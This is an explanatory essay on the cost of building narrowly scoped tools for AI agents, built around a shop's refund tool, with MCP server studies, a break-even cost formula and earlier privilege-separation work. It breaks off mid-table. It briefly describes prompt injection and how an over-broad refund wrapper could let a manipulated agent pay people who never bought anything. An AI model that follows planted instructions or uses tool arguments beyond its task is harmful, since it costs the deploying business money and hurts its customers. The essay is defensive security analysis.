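# The engineering cost of narrowly scoped tools for AI agents

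## Narrow tools and general access for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in software. Whoever deploys one has to decide whether to give it general access or a set of narrow tools. General access lets the agent do whatever its credentials allow, through an interface such as a command line, a web browser or a free-form connection to a company's online service. A narrow tool permits one kind of operation, checks every request against set limits and logs it. Narrow tools limit the damage when the model makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it, but they take labour to build and maintain, and they prevent the agent from doing some tasks.

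### How an agent acts on other software

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model lists the steps and the user then opens the calendar, creates the ticket and sends the email.

A tool takes over one of those steps. It is an operation that the agent can call by name, with arguments (values such as a date or a sum of money), and whose result it reads. A program that runs around the model adds descriptions of the available tools to the model's input. To call a tool, the model writes structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. The program runs the operation and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another call or its final answer. Every action on the outside system therefore passes through code that somebody wrote, and that code is a natural place for limits.

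Most services that an agent might act on have an API (application programming interface), a set of operations that other programs can request over the web. Each operation has an address, called an endpoint, and its own arguments. Many companies also publish an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of the operations, their arguments and how a program proves its identity. The API of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has over 600 operations. One of them searches for projects, and its specification entry lists a required search text and an optional sort order with four permitted values.

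A program needs a credential to use an API. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how agents receive permission to act, notes that a service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked program presenting the same key. A scoped credential is a key or account that the service restricts to certain data or operations. This helps, but the restriction is usually coarse. In the review's example, permission to send email doesn't limit who can receive it.

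A wrapper is code that sits between an agent and an existing service and passes on selected requests. Agents and wrappers need a shared format, and the most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called MCP servers use it to offer tools to agents. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification defines two main messages. The agent's side sends the first to get a list of tools, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema that formally defines the arguments and their types. It sends the second to call a tool by name and supply the arguments.

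The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is very widely used. In July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools that developers had created on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Four interfaces to one payment service

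When a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, an online shop's customer-support agent might look up the order and issue a refund if the shop's policy allows it. If the shop takes payments through Square, the refund can go through an endpoint in Square's API. The example request in Square's *Refund payment* fits in a single command containing the identifier of the original payment, an amount, a reason and the secret token that authorises the request. The shop could give the agent access to that endpoint in at least four ways.

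| Interface | What the agent fills in | What else it can do | What the log can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell holding the API key | Any command | Everything the key and the computer's user account permit | Command lines, if the computer keeps them |
| Generic request tool | The type, address and content of a request | Every other operation the key covers | The full text of each request |
| Refund wrapper | Any argument of the refund endpoint | Refunds of any size the provider accepts, including to other cards | The arguments and the provider's reply |
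| `refund_order` tool | Order number, amount, reason | Nothing beyond refunds under the cap to the original customer | Order, customer, amount, result of each check, rejected calls |

A shell is a computer's command line. With the key stored there, the agent can send Square's one-line command, and the shop has almost nothing to build. The agent can also read the files on that machine, install programs, or copy the key somewhere else. A script that the agent writes and runs may appear in the log as one line, whatever it does. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to avoid open-ended tools like this where they can. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an application that only needs to write a file. If it does so through a shell, it can run any other command as well, so OWASP suggests using a tool that only writes files. Practitioners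 have since become more worried about excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

The generic request tool improves on the shell. Its code holds the key and attaches it to each request, so the agent never handles the key and has no access to the shop's computer. But the agent can still perform every operation the key covers, which may include charging stored cards or editing customer records. The number of tools is a poor guide to the breadth of access here, because the agent has only one. The MCP specification's examples include a tool of the same type, `execute_sql`, which accepts the text of any database query.

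The refund wrapper looks narrow because it exposes one endpoint, and the agent cannot use it to charge a card or delete a customer. It is also the easiest kind of wrapper to write, because the programmer can copy the endpoint's arguments into the tool's schema and forward whatever the agent sends. Many of the tools companies publish look like this. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 official MCP servers and found that 88.6% relied wholly or partly on an API the vendor already had, with 92% implementing their tools as bare API wrappers. GitHub's own server exposes 51 tools for the 600-odd operations in its API, so GitHub did choose which operations to offer. Its search tool, though, copies the underlying endpoint's arguments almost word for word and forwards the request.

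A refund wrapper that forwards every argument it receives is dangerous. Square's refund endpoint has an argument called `unlinked`. When it is true, the refund has no connection to any earlier payment, and the request must give a destination and omit the original payment's identifier. Square's documentation includes an example that sends ten dollars to a card this way, with "Buyer returned goods" as the reason. An agent with the wrapper could therefore pay someone who never bought anything. Square requires the destination card to be on file already or come through a payment form, which makes an attack somewhat harder. The payment company Checkout.com has a comparable operation, described in its guide *Refund a payment without a reference*, for which the caller only has to supply a card number.

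A list of permitted tools does not make access narrow, because it restricts which operations the agent calls but not the arguments it passes to them. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a recurring weakness of deployed agents, in which operators cut the number of visible tools but leave each remaining tool with broad powers. For example, in the current version of MCP, each request carries the tool's name in a header, outside the main content, so that a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can allow or block the call without opening it. Arguments such as the amount and the destination are only in the main content, unless the server's author marks them to be copied into headers too.

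Stein uses "narrow-purpose" to mean that a tool reaches a constrained environment, such as a single API, and classes 85.7% of public MCP tools this way. A refund wrapper with unchecked arguments would qualify, so the figure doesn't measure how many tools limit their arguments.

The `refund_order` tool takes an order number, an amount and a reason. Its code looks up the order in the shop's database and confirms that it belongs to the customer in the conversation. It compares the amount with a cap, say 100 dollars, and with whatever remains of the original payment. Then it fills in the payment identifier itself, adds a code that stops a retried request from paying twice, sends the request and writes a log entry. The agent has no argument in which to put a destination, which is safer than letting it propose one and checking the proposal. (It also means that the agent cannot help a customer whose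 old card no longer exists.)

The input schema can set some of these limits, such as a maximum amount or a set of permitted values. It can't check who owns the order, because that requires a database lookup, and the customer's identity has to come from the login, not from anything the model writes. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers should similarly check the caller's permission on every call that uses a reference code issued by a tool, such as a shopping basket number, because knowing the code should not be enough. The specification also requires servers to validate all inputs, but someone at the shop has to decide the rules, such as the 100-dollar limit.

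The logs differ in usefulness as well as completeness. A full record of generic requests contains every refund, but a reviewer has to work out which order and customer each one concerned. Surapani and colleagues want a log to include the instruction behind the call, the authority it ran under, the inputs and outputs with sensitive fields removed, and the decision and the rule that produced it. A purpose-built tool can record most of this in labelled fields. The payment provider's own records are unlikely to supply the missing details, because a service can often identify only the credential holder, which in all four cases is the shop.

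### The levels at which access can narrow

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. Surapani and colleagues argue that for agents the principle has to apply at several levels, and they list five. For the refund agent they might look like this:

- Tool list: the agent has `look_up_order` and `refund_order`, and no tool for changing the shop's bank details. MCP allows a server to return different lists to callers with different permissions.
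- Invocation, meaning whether the current step needs the tool at all: a refund call succeeds while the agent is handling a complaint about an order and fails while it is answering a question about opening hours.
- Argument: the amount stays under the cap and the order belongs to the customer who is writing.
- Returned data: `look_up_order` returns the items, the price and the delivery status, but no card details.
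- Delegation: if the agent hands the job of summarising old emails to a second agent, that second agent can read the emails and cannot issue refunds.

The code inside `refund_order` handles the argument level well and can trim the data it returns. It does much less for the invocation level, because it receives the tool call but not the conversation that led to it. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. A check close to the model has more context about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the payment service is hard to bypass but has little context. They therefore recommend combining several checks.

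MCP lets a server label a tool with hints about its effects, but the hints do not restrict what the tool can do. GitHub's search tool, for example, has a hint marking it as read-only. Under the specification, the agent's side is to treat hints as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It is unclear whether agents pay attention to them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports finding no earlier evaluation of the question.

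### Refunds that pass every check

Suppose the parcel did arrive and the customer is lying. The order number is correct, the amount is under the cap, the money goes back to the original card, and the log entry is complete. The refund is still a mistake, and nothing in `refund_order` can detect it. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may pass every check on its form and still violate the purpose of the task. One of their own examples has the same gap. A travel agent may charge a user's card up to 1,500 dollars for the cheapest flight to Tokyo. The cheapest fare it finds is 847 dollars, but the cap would also have allowed a 1,400-dollar ticket.

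The same applies when the agent is the one deceived. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent reads, and the model follows it as if its operator had written it. A support agent is badly exposed because it reads messages from strangers all day. Surapani and colleagues observe that the severity of an injection depends on the authority the agent has at that moment, not on how clever the text is, so a narrow tool limits the damage. A successful attack through `refund_order` yields undeserved refunds of up to 100 dollars to people who had paid the shop at least that much, whereas an attack through the shell could expose the key.

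Small losses can still add up, because a cap on each call doesn't limit the total. A trick that works once may work for hundreds of customers before anyone notices, unless the tool also keeps a daily sum. OWASP classes logging and rate limits as measures that reduce the damage but don't prevent the misuse. A log lets the shop find the bad refunds the next morning, but the money has gone by then. OWASP recommends that a person approve each high-impact action beforehand. An approver who looks at the evidence can catch a bad reason, but Surapani and colleagues warn that people click through approval requests mechanically when they get too many.

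All of this also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the payment service. If the shop gives the agent `refund_order` and also a shell, for some unrelated task, on a computer that stores the API key, the cap and the ownership check protect very little.

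## What counts as the cost of a narrow tool

The cost that matters in choosing narrow tools is the difference between what they cost and what general access costs. Once the shop takes the shell and the API key away from the agent, somebody has to write and maintain a tool for every other job the agent did through them. Counting all of that work as the cost of the choice overstates it, because general access costs money too. Writers on AI safety use the term "safety tax" for this kind of difference, meaning the extra cost or lost performance of the safer version of a system compared with the less safe one.

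### What general access costs

Giving an agent a shell and a key takes minutes, but running it responsibly takes longer. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, argue that businesses should give agents a terminal (in effect a shell) instead of a catalogue of ready-made tools. Even so, they list a good deal that should surround it:

- a container, which is a sealed-off environment where the agent's commands can't reach the rest of the computer
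- network access to the one business platform and nothing else
- a proxy, a small program that holds the credential, attaches it to outgoing requests, and can block or log each one
- a scoped credential for the agent's role, with auditing on the platform's side

Someone has to set up and maintain all of this. Bechard and colleagues' cost figures leave this work out because their test system had no such proxy and the agent could read its own credentials.

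General access also takes people's time after deployment, both to review free-form logs and to repair records after the agent's small mistakes. Large mistakes belong with incident losses, and including them here too would count them twice. Other costs, such as storing the key safely and testing the agent as a whole, apply to both narrow tools and general access, so they cancel out.

### Build, maintenance, running cost and lost tasks

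The build cost of a tool is the one-off labour of designing, writing, testing and reviewing it. For `refund_order`, this includes deciding on the 100-dollar cap, which may take longer than writing the code that enforces it.

Maintenance cost is the recurring labour of keeping the tool correct as services, protocols, models and tasks change. It needs its own term because tools keep changing after release. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle changing MCP servers, compared the first and latest versions of published servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

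Saving effort on building a tool can also make it harder to maintain. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) compared how well AI coding agents did the same maintenance tasks on two versions of a codebase, one previously modified by human developers and the other by agents. The success rate was 33.6% on the developers' version and 19.6% on the agents' version, using a measure of success that also required preserving earlier work. All the maintainers were AI systems, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer a person would need.

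Running cost is what the firm pays each time the agent does a task, mostly for tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers charge), plus the time people spend waiting. The evidence is mixed on whether narrow tools lower this cost by leaving the agent less to work out. Bechard and colleagues tested agents on three business platforms. On the 444 tasks that each type of agent could in principle do, an agent with ready-made MCP tools cost 56 cents a task with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a terminal agent cost 47 cents. With the larger Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with ready-made tools still cost 56 cents, but the terminal agent cost 99. On the full set of 729 tasks, an agent with a single generic request tool was cheaper than either, at 15 cents a task with Sonnet and 25 with Opus. The ready-made tools had no limits tailored to a firm, so the figures are a proxy for the running cost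 of narrow tools.

The remaining cost is coverage loss, meaning the tasks an agent could do with general access but can't do with the tools it has. For example, when a customer's old card no longer exists, a member of staff has to arrange the refund. Tasks the agent would fail even with general access don't count, because narrow tools didn't cause those failures. Coverage loss also includes tasks the shop blocked on purpose, since someone still has to deal with the customer.

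### Who pays

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the person who asks for a task, the organisation that deploys the agent and the service that carries out the request. The costs fall on them differently.

| Cost | Service vendor | Deploying firm | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Writes a general wrapper for its own API | Chooses tools, adds its own limits, vets other people's servers | Usually nothing |
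| Maintenance | Updates the wrapper when the API changes | Retests, and revises limits when policies or models change | Puts up with breakages |
| Running | Handles the requests | Pays for tokens | Waits for replies |
| Coverage loss | Little | Pays staff to finish the task | Waits for a person, or gives up |

A shared standard shrinks the vendor's part of the build cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument. If each of N agent frameworks needs a custom connector to each of M services, developers have to write N × M connectors. With a common protocol, each framework and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of N + M implementations. For 20 frameworks and 50 services, the number falls from 1,000 to 70. These figures don't measure hours, and they cover only the work that every customer shares. Square could publish one refund wrapper for all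 its merchants, but each merchant would still have to set its own cap and connect the tool to its own order database.

Vendors mostly leave that part undone. Mastouri and colleagues found that 64 of the 87 official MCP servers that relied entirely on a vendor's web API exposed every tool, with no setting to switch some off. Only three had tools with controls such as caching, rate limits or response cleaning. According to Stein, agent developers, established businesses and open-source volunteers also publish servers. A firm that adopts one of these avoids most of the work of writing a server but has to vet it.

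*MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a test of agents on real MCP servers, reports how long such checking took. A team of three spent seven days screening candidates and kept 33 servers with 188 tools in total. That is up to 21 person-days, or roughly five hours per server kept. The team was looking for servers suited to a benchmark, though, and a security review of a payment tool would probably take longer.

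The firm that chose the interface doesn't bear all the losses from an incident. If an agent leaks customers' addresses, the customers bear part of the harm. A firm that counts only its own losses will undervalue narrow tools from its customers' point of view.

### The formula

From the deploying firm's side, the extra cost of narrow tools in a year is:

```
extra yearly cost =
    (build cost of narrow tools - build cost of general access) / years of use
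  + difference in yearly maintenance
  + tasks per year x share lost x cost of handling a lost task
```

Narrow tools are worth having when their extra yearly cost is less than the yearly reduction in expected loss from incidents. In the simplest case, that reduction is the drop in the yearly chance of an incident multiplied by the loss from one incident. Dividing the extra yearly cost by the drop in chance gives a break-even loss per incident, above which the tools are justified.

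For simplicity, the formula spreads the build cost evenly over the years of use and ignores interest. It treats incidents as equally large under both interfaces, but a cap on refunds also makes them smaller, so the formula somewhat undervalues narrow tools. It leaves out running cost, which a firm can add as tasks per year multiplied by the difference in cost per task.

### A worked example

Suppose the shop's support agent needs 12 tools to look up orders, issue refunds, change delivery addresses and so on. Every input below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow.

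| Assumption | Narrow tools | Sandboxed general access |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost | 12 tools × 3 days × $800 = $28,800 | 10 days × $800 = $8,000 |
| Yearly maintenance | $7,200 | $2,000 |
| Years of use | 3 | 3 |
| Tasks per year | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Tasks lost, compared with general access | 10%, at $5 each | None |
| Yearly chance of a serious incident | 5 percentage points lower | Baseline |

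The day rate of 800 dollars seems reasonable for the United States and high for many other countries. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the median wage for software developers at 135,980 dollars a year in May 2025, or about 523 dollars for each of 260 weekdays. That leaves about 277 dollars a day for benefits, equipment, management and holidays. The 5 dollars for a lost task would pay for ten minutes of work by a support worker who costs the shop 30 dollars an hour.

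The build costs differ by 20,800 dollars, or 6,933 a year over three years, and maintenance costs differ by 5,200 a year. The engineering difference is therefore about 12,133 dollars a year. (Compared with a bare, unsecured shell, it would be 16,800.) Dividing 12,133 by 0.05 gives a break-even loss of about 243,000 dollars.

Losing 10% of 50,000 tasks at 5 dollars each adds 25,000 dollars a year, which brings the total to 37,133 dollars and raises the break-even loss to about 743,000 dollars. Two thirds of the extra cost now comes from lost tasks, so even if the shop could build all 12 tools for free, the break-even loss would only fall to about 551,000 dollars. The 10% may also be too low, since the ready-made ServiceNow tools that Bechard and colleagues tested could not do 210 of the 330 tasks on that platform.

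Running costs could matter as much as engineering costs. Bechard and colleagues found that narrow tools cost 9 cents more per task with Sonnet, which would add 4,500 dollars a year at 50,000 tasks. With Opus, narrow tools cost 43 cents less per task, which would save 21,500 dollars a year, more than the whole engineering difference. A shop with only 12 short tool descriptions for the model to read might do better than either figure suggests, but it would have to measure this with its own model and tasks.

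The least certain input is the assumed cut of 5 percentage points in the yearly chance of an incident. If narrow tools cut it by only 1 point, the break-even loss is 3.7 million dollars if the cost of lost tasks is counted and 1.2 million if it isn't. A firm that can estimate its engineering costs to within a few thousand dollars may still have little idea whether narrow tools are worth their cost.

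### The effect of scale

The cost of lost tasks grows with the number of tasks the agent handles, while the difference in engineering cost stays the same. The table varies only the number of tasks, except in its last column. That column also replaces the fixed 5-point reduction with one proportional to volume, so that narrow tools prevent one incident for every million tasks.

| Tasks per year | Extra yearly cost | Extra cost per task | Break-even loss, fixed reduction | Break-even loss, reduction grows with volume |
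|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $14,633 | $2.93 | $293,000 | $2.9 million |
| 50,000 | $37,133 | $0.74 | $743,000 | $743,000 |
| 500,000 | $262,133 | $0.52 | $5.2 million | $524,000 |

The two right-hand columns give opposite results. With a fixed reduction, a busy shop needs a much larger potential loss to justify narrow tools than a quiet one does. If the reduction grows with volume, narrow tools are harder to justify for the quiet shop. Which column applies depends on the kind of incident, and most firms probably face both kinds. A key left readable on a server is a danger whether the agent handles ten messages a day or a thousand, while the risk of prompt injection should rise with the number of messages.

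A large shop would also add tools rather than keep losing 10% of its tasks. On the assumptions above, a thirteenth tool costs 2,400 dollars to build and 600 a year to maintain, or 1,400 a year in all, so it pays for itself if it recovers 280 tasks a year. That is 5.6% of the tasks at a shop with 5,000 a year, but only 0.06% at one with 500,000. The larger shop can afford tools for quite rare requests, so the bottom row of the table overstates its costs. The calculation ignores any risk the new tool brings, and for something like refunds to a different card, that risk might be why the shop left it out.

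### Measuring the labour

The figure of 3 days per tool is an assumption because no published study appears to record the total hours people spend on narrow tools, including argument limits, logging and a security review. A few studies come close enough to show what hours can and can't measure.

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Code2MCP*, timed people writing wrappers for agents. They gave ten graduate students, each with at least three years of Python experience, several open-source scientific software projects to turn into MCP servers. The students read the MCP specification and a worked example before timing began. Completion times were on the order of hours per project. This is a direct measurement, but of a smaller job than the shop's, because a server passed once it started and at least three documented functions worked. It did not need limits on arguments, a log or a second person's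 review. Timing also stopped when an attempt ran out of its allotted budget, so the averages understate the time needed for the hardest projects.

*LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record for ordinary web APIs, from the truck maker Volvo. It covers a system through which apps read and control a vehicle's functions. Engineers with an AI coding assistant needed about 5.1 hours per endpoint. They spent 1.5 hours writing the code that reads and writes the vehicle's internal signals, and 1.1 assembling the finished endpoint. They spent the other 2.5 working out which signals each property in the API corresponded to, and in what units. A shop would face the same kind of problem in deciding what counts as "whatever remains of the original payment".

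Other ways of counting give much larger figures for the same project. Defining a single API could take up to ten weeks from first specification to deployable code, because developers had to go back to specialists whenever a document was ambiguous. The system needed 15 to 20 full-time engineers to deliver somewhat more than 100 APIs. Each year of that staffing comes to very roughly 30 to 40 working days per API, compared with 5.1 hours of hands-on work. The figures differ because they include different amounts of waiting, coordination and upkeep, so a firm that budgets from the smallest one will run short.

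If the shop's 12 tools took 5.1 hours each at 100 dollars an hour, they would cost 6,120 dollars, less than the assumed 8,000 for sandboxing general access. At 30 days each, they would cost 288,000 dollars. Estimates elsewhere cover a similar range of tasks, but not a range of organisations. For example, *webMCP* (2025), a proposal for making websites easier for agents to operate, estimates that authoring takes 15 to 30 minutes for a simple form and 8 to 16 hours for a complete checkout.

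Researchers often count lines of code instead, since anyone can check the result. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for coding agents, reports that connecting the tool to three existing agents meant changing 39 to 42 lines in each. The paper uses line counts rather than time on the grounds that time is more subjective and depends more on how well a developer knows the code. That objection to timing is fair, but learning the code is part of the cost. The developers had to study each agent's code before they could make those changes, and the line count leaves that work out.

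Commits, the saved batches of changes in a project's history, have a similar weakness, because one may hold a week's work and another a corrected typo. AI assistance has made both measures less reliable as measures of human effort, because an agent can produce hundreds of lines in minutes. Stein found signs of AI help in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, so lines or commits from the two dates don't represent the same amount of human effort.

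The number of tools is the easiest thing to count, and the worked example uses it. It is a fairly good measure for simple wrappers. Mastouri and colleagues matched 968 tools to the operations behind them, and 89.8% corresponded to exactly one. Other tools can be much bigger, such as `manage_incident` from the security company GitGuardian, which covers five operations, including assigning, resolving and reopening an incident. Splitting it into five tools would multiply the count without adding much work. Two tools that each call one operation can also take very different amounts of work, if one just forwards its arguments and the other checks them against a database. A vendor's median of 18 tools per server is therefore not a reliable guide to how much work 18 carefully limited tools would take.

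As AI agents do more of the programming, teams may count tokens instead of hours when they estimate cost. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix people and AI agents, puts a new feature at 2 million input tokens, 40,000 output tokens and 100 tool calls, and a bug fix at 400,000 input tokens. These figures are assumptions, and the paper states that there is no direct scientific evidence for the exact cost of a feature. Tokens measure running cost directly, because the deploying firm pays for them. They are an incomplete measure of build cost, because they leave out the time people spend on decisions, such as limiting refunds to 100 dollars, and on checking that the code enforces them.

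## The labour of building wrappers

Part of building `refund_order` is close to copying, because Square already publishes the refund endpoint's arguments and their types. The shop's own rules, such as the 100-dollar cap and the ownership check, have to come from people who know the shop.

### The steps of building one tool

Building a narrow tool takes roughly eight steps. An OpenAPI specification helps with most of them, but not equally.

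| Step | What a specification can supply | What the shop has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the operation | A list of endpoints | Which jobs the agent does and which stay with staff |
| Limit the arguments | Types, required fields, permitted values | The 100-dollar cap, the ownership check, the ban on `unlinked` refunds |
| Authenticate | The kind of credential and its place in the request | Whose account to use, and how the tool learns who the customer is |
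| Handle errors | The service's error codes | When to retry, and how much to reveal to the agent |
| Describe the tool | The vendor's summary of the endpoint | When the agent should use the tool and when it shouldn't |
| Log calls | Field names | What to keep, what to hide, and who reads it |
| Test | Examples of valid requests | Requests that must fail, such as a refund on a stranger's order |
| Review security | Very little | Ways to misuse the tool, alone or with the agent's other tools |

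Even a published specification needs checking against the live service. Mastouri and colleagues found that the specification published for ADP had a placeholder where the web address should be. GitLab's specification listed a project identifier as a number, although the service treats it as text. Notion's marked some operations as open to anyone, although its servers require a login.

The questions in the right-hand column can delay a project for longer, because the programmer may not know the answers. Suppose a customer paid $150 and has already been refunded $90. The tool should reject a request for another $80, which is under the cap but more than the $60 that remains. But if the customer used a discount code or paid partly in store credit, the programmer may have to ask someone in finance how to calculate the remaining amount.

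Writing error messages and tests also takes judgement. If `refund_order` returns an error saying that order 4417 belongs to somebody else, it confirms to a possible attacker that the order exists. A vaguer message is safer but less helpful to an agent that has misread a digit. A programmer can generate tests from the specification to check that well-formed refunds succeed, but a narrow tool mostly needs tests that bad refunds fail, and a person has to come up with those cases.

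### What published servers contain

The study of official MCP servers by Mastouri and colleagues gives the best available picture of which steps developers have done. The researchers started with the 345 servers in Anthropic's official catalogue on 31 July 2025. They dropped 66 entries without working source code, then 114 whose vendors had no publicly documented REST API. REST is the usual kind of web API, in which each request applies a standard method such as GET or DELETE to an address. Finally, they dropped 49 with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, a rough sign of interest in a project. That left 116 servers, but the researchers could not analyse two of them because they build a different list of tools for each user.

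On 87 of the remaining 114 servers, every tool calls the vendor's REST API. The researchers traced each tool's code from the agent's call to the outgoing request and classed 80 of the 87 servers (92%) as bare. A bare tool turns its arguments into a request, sends it and returns the reply. It may also handle authentication, formatting, errors and results that run over several pages. The researchers classed a server as bare only if none of its tools had more logic than that.

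Developers of bare servers therefore worked on several of the eight steps. They chose operations, set up credentials, wrote descriptions and handled errors. They seldom generated the code from a specification, and only 4.6% of the tools on these servers were made that way. The study found no sign of business-specific rules on these servers, but it had no category for them, so a one-line cap on an argument might have been counted as routine request handling.

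The other seven servers have 200 tools, and 113 of these do more than pass requests through. Some combine several requests into one result, and some pass the reply through a second language model. Three of the servers, Honeycomb, Astra DB and Bright Data, have tools with controls such as rate limits. Fewer than three may have added safety controls, because the study counts caching as a control and caching mainly makes a tool faster. The payment company Cashfree is among the seven only because two of its 39 tools use a language model. The other 37 only pass requests through.

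Most of what vendors have published is thus the part of a narrow tool that takes little work to build, partly because only the merchant can set limits such as a refund cap. The finding also reflects the study's sample, which includes only public, officially listed servers, while a shop's own `refund_order` would be in a private code repository. The finding is good evidence that a buyer who installs a vendor's server still has to write the business rules, but it doesn't show how many buyers do so.

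### Narrowing by leaving operations out

Vendors do narrow access in one way, by offering only some of their operations. For 42 of the servers, Mastouri and colleagues could compare the tools with an official OpenAPI specification. The specifications listed 6,966 operations, and the servers' 968 matched tools covered 1,013 of them. The median server exposed 19% of its vendor's operations, and only five servers exposed every operation.

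The share depends heavily on the size of the API. The median was 68% for the ten APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% for the eight with more than 300. The two groups in between had medians of 14% and 19%. The absolute numbers differ much less, since 68% of 25 operations is 17 and 6% of 300 is 18. Many vendors seem to settle on a toolset of around that size, regardless of how much their service can do.

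Safety is probably not the main reason for that number. Mastouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Kate and colleagues in which language models' performance fell by 7% to 85% as the list of tools grew. Vendors therefore have a practical motive to keep their lists short. That motive weakens if newer models choose well among hundreds of tools, and vendors may then expose more.

The choice of operations looks more like caution. Across all 42 APIs combined, the servers exposed 19% of the operations that only read data, 11% of those that create or change it, and 7% of those that delete it. Mastouri and colleagues also grouped operations by subject and averaged the exposed share across APIs. The average was 41% for analytics, but only 11% for managing users, 10% for settings, 6% for authentication and 5% for setting permissions. They conclude that developers filtered operations deliberately.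 The figures are consistent with that, but developers may also have left out administrative operations because few users asked an agent to perform them.

These categories are a poor guide to financial risk. The study counts an operation as destructive if it uses the DELETE method. A refund request creates a new record, so it counts as an ordinary change, like adding a comment to a document. The study also groups payments by subject with invoices, prices and stock, and servers exposed 29% of that group on average, more than most others. Operations that send money out of a business therefore don't fall into the categories that vendors mostly leave out.

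All these shares are approximate. The researchers matched tools to operations by hand for ten servers and used the language model GPT-4.1 for the rest. In a test on the ten hand-matched servers, the model's matches were exactly the same as the researchers' for 78% of tools.

Vendors most often narrow these servers by leaving an operation out, which takes almost no work because there is no tool to write. But this only lets a vendor withhold refunds, for example, from every agent or permit them. A shop that wants to allow only small refunds to the original card still has to write those limits.

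### Tools built around tasks

Copying endpoints one by one may also be a poor way to build tools that agents can use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem* summarises a 2026 talk on building more than 1,000 MCP tools. The speaker, Sam Partee, heads engineering at Arcade, which sells tooling for agents and so benefits if buyers think good tools are hard to make.

Partee mainly advises building each tool around a task. Finding the customer who complained last week and scheduling a follow-up might involve five endpoints. If each endpoint is a separate tool, the agent has to call them in the right order and pass the right data from one to the next. Partee cites benchmarks in which sequences of six or more calls failed over half the time. Failure rates like these depend on the model and quickly go out of date, but putting the sequence in code also lets developers enforce a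 rule at every step, as `refund_order` does when it checks ownership before contacting Square.

A tool that performs a whole task takes more work to build than five tools that each copy one endpoint. The programmer has to decide what happens if the third of five requests fails after the first two have changed something. Few published tools combine requests in this way. Mastouri and colleagues found 99 tools that combined several operations, but 53 of them only merged different ways of reading the same data.

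Partee also argues that the description matters more than almost anything else in a tool's design. In more than 20,000 of Arcade's evaluations, the description had a larger effect than the tool's name on whether the agent chose correctly. Rewriting descriptions without changing the code cut errors roughly tenfold in the company's nightly tests. Those figures come from a seller, but independent researchers have also found problems with descriptions. Hasan and colleagues, cited by Mastouri and colleagues, examined 856 MCP tools and found that 97.1% had at least one flaw in their descriptions and 56% did not state their purpose clearly.

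A description copied from a specification is therefore only a first draft, and improving it adds to the build cost. Partee recommends treating it like code and revising it repeatedly, and Arcade's method requires someone to write and run a set of test tasks. The talk also suggests giving one agent at most about 20 tools, close to the median of 18 on the official servers. A shop with 12 tools is within that limit, but a firm that needs 60 would have to divide the work among several agents, which adds design work.

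### Earlier programs with narrow interfaces

Programmers did similar work long before language models, when they split programs into parts so that an attacker who took over one part would not gain the permissions of the whole program. Several of them measured how much effort this took.

OpenSSH lets people log in to remote computers. Its server once handled every connection with full control of the machine, so a single programming error could give an attacker that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the work between two processes. The first reads network input and has no special rights. For anything that requires them, it asks the second, called the monitor, which accepts only a short list of requests. For example, the first process can ask the monitor to sign a message with the server's secret key, but it never receives the key. `refund_order`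 has the same design, with Square's key kept on the monitor's side.

Dividing OpenSSH required changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines, or 2%, and adding about 3,000. Afterwards two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special rights, and logins were not noticeably slower. Provos and colleagues add that the source code became better organised, because they had to tidy the connections between its parts before separating them. They measured the effort only in lines of code, not in hours.

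The effort also depends on what the operating system provides. Capsicum, an addition to the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program give up access to everything except the files and connections it already holds. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes applying it to several programs. For tcpdump, which displays network traffic, a basic version took two added lines of code and a more careful one took about ten. Even the two-line version stopped tcpdump from looking up the names of computers until the researchers switched it to a separate lookup service.

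Splitting the compression program gzip into two parts, one of them sandboxed, took 409 lines, about 16% of its source code, because nobody had designed it to run that way. The researchers then noticed that the new version was unexpectedly faster than the old one. The user's choice of compression level was not reaching the sandboxed part, so gzip was using the wrong method, and the compiler had reported no error. A shop could make the same kind of mistake if its wrapper dropped an argument that changes what a refund means.

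Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, is the clearest comparison. Its developers needed to confine the part that displays web pages, and by 2010 it had six ways to do this across different operating systems.

| System and method | Lines | Notes from Watson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
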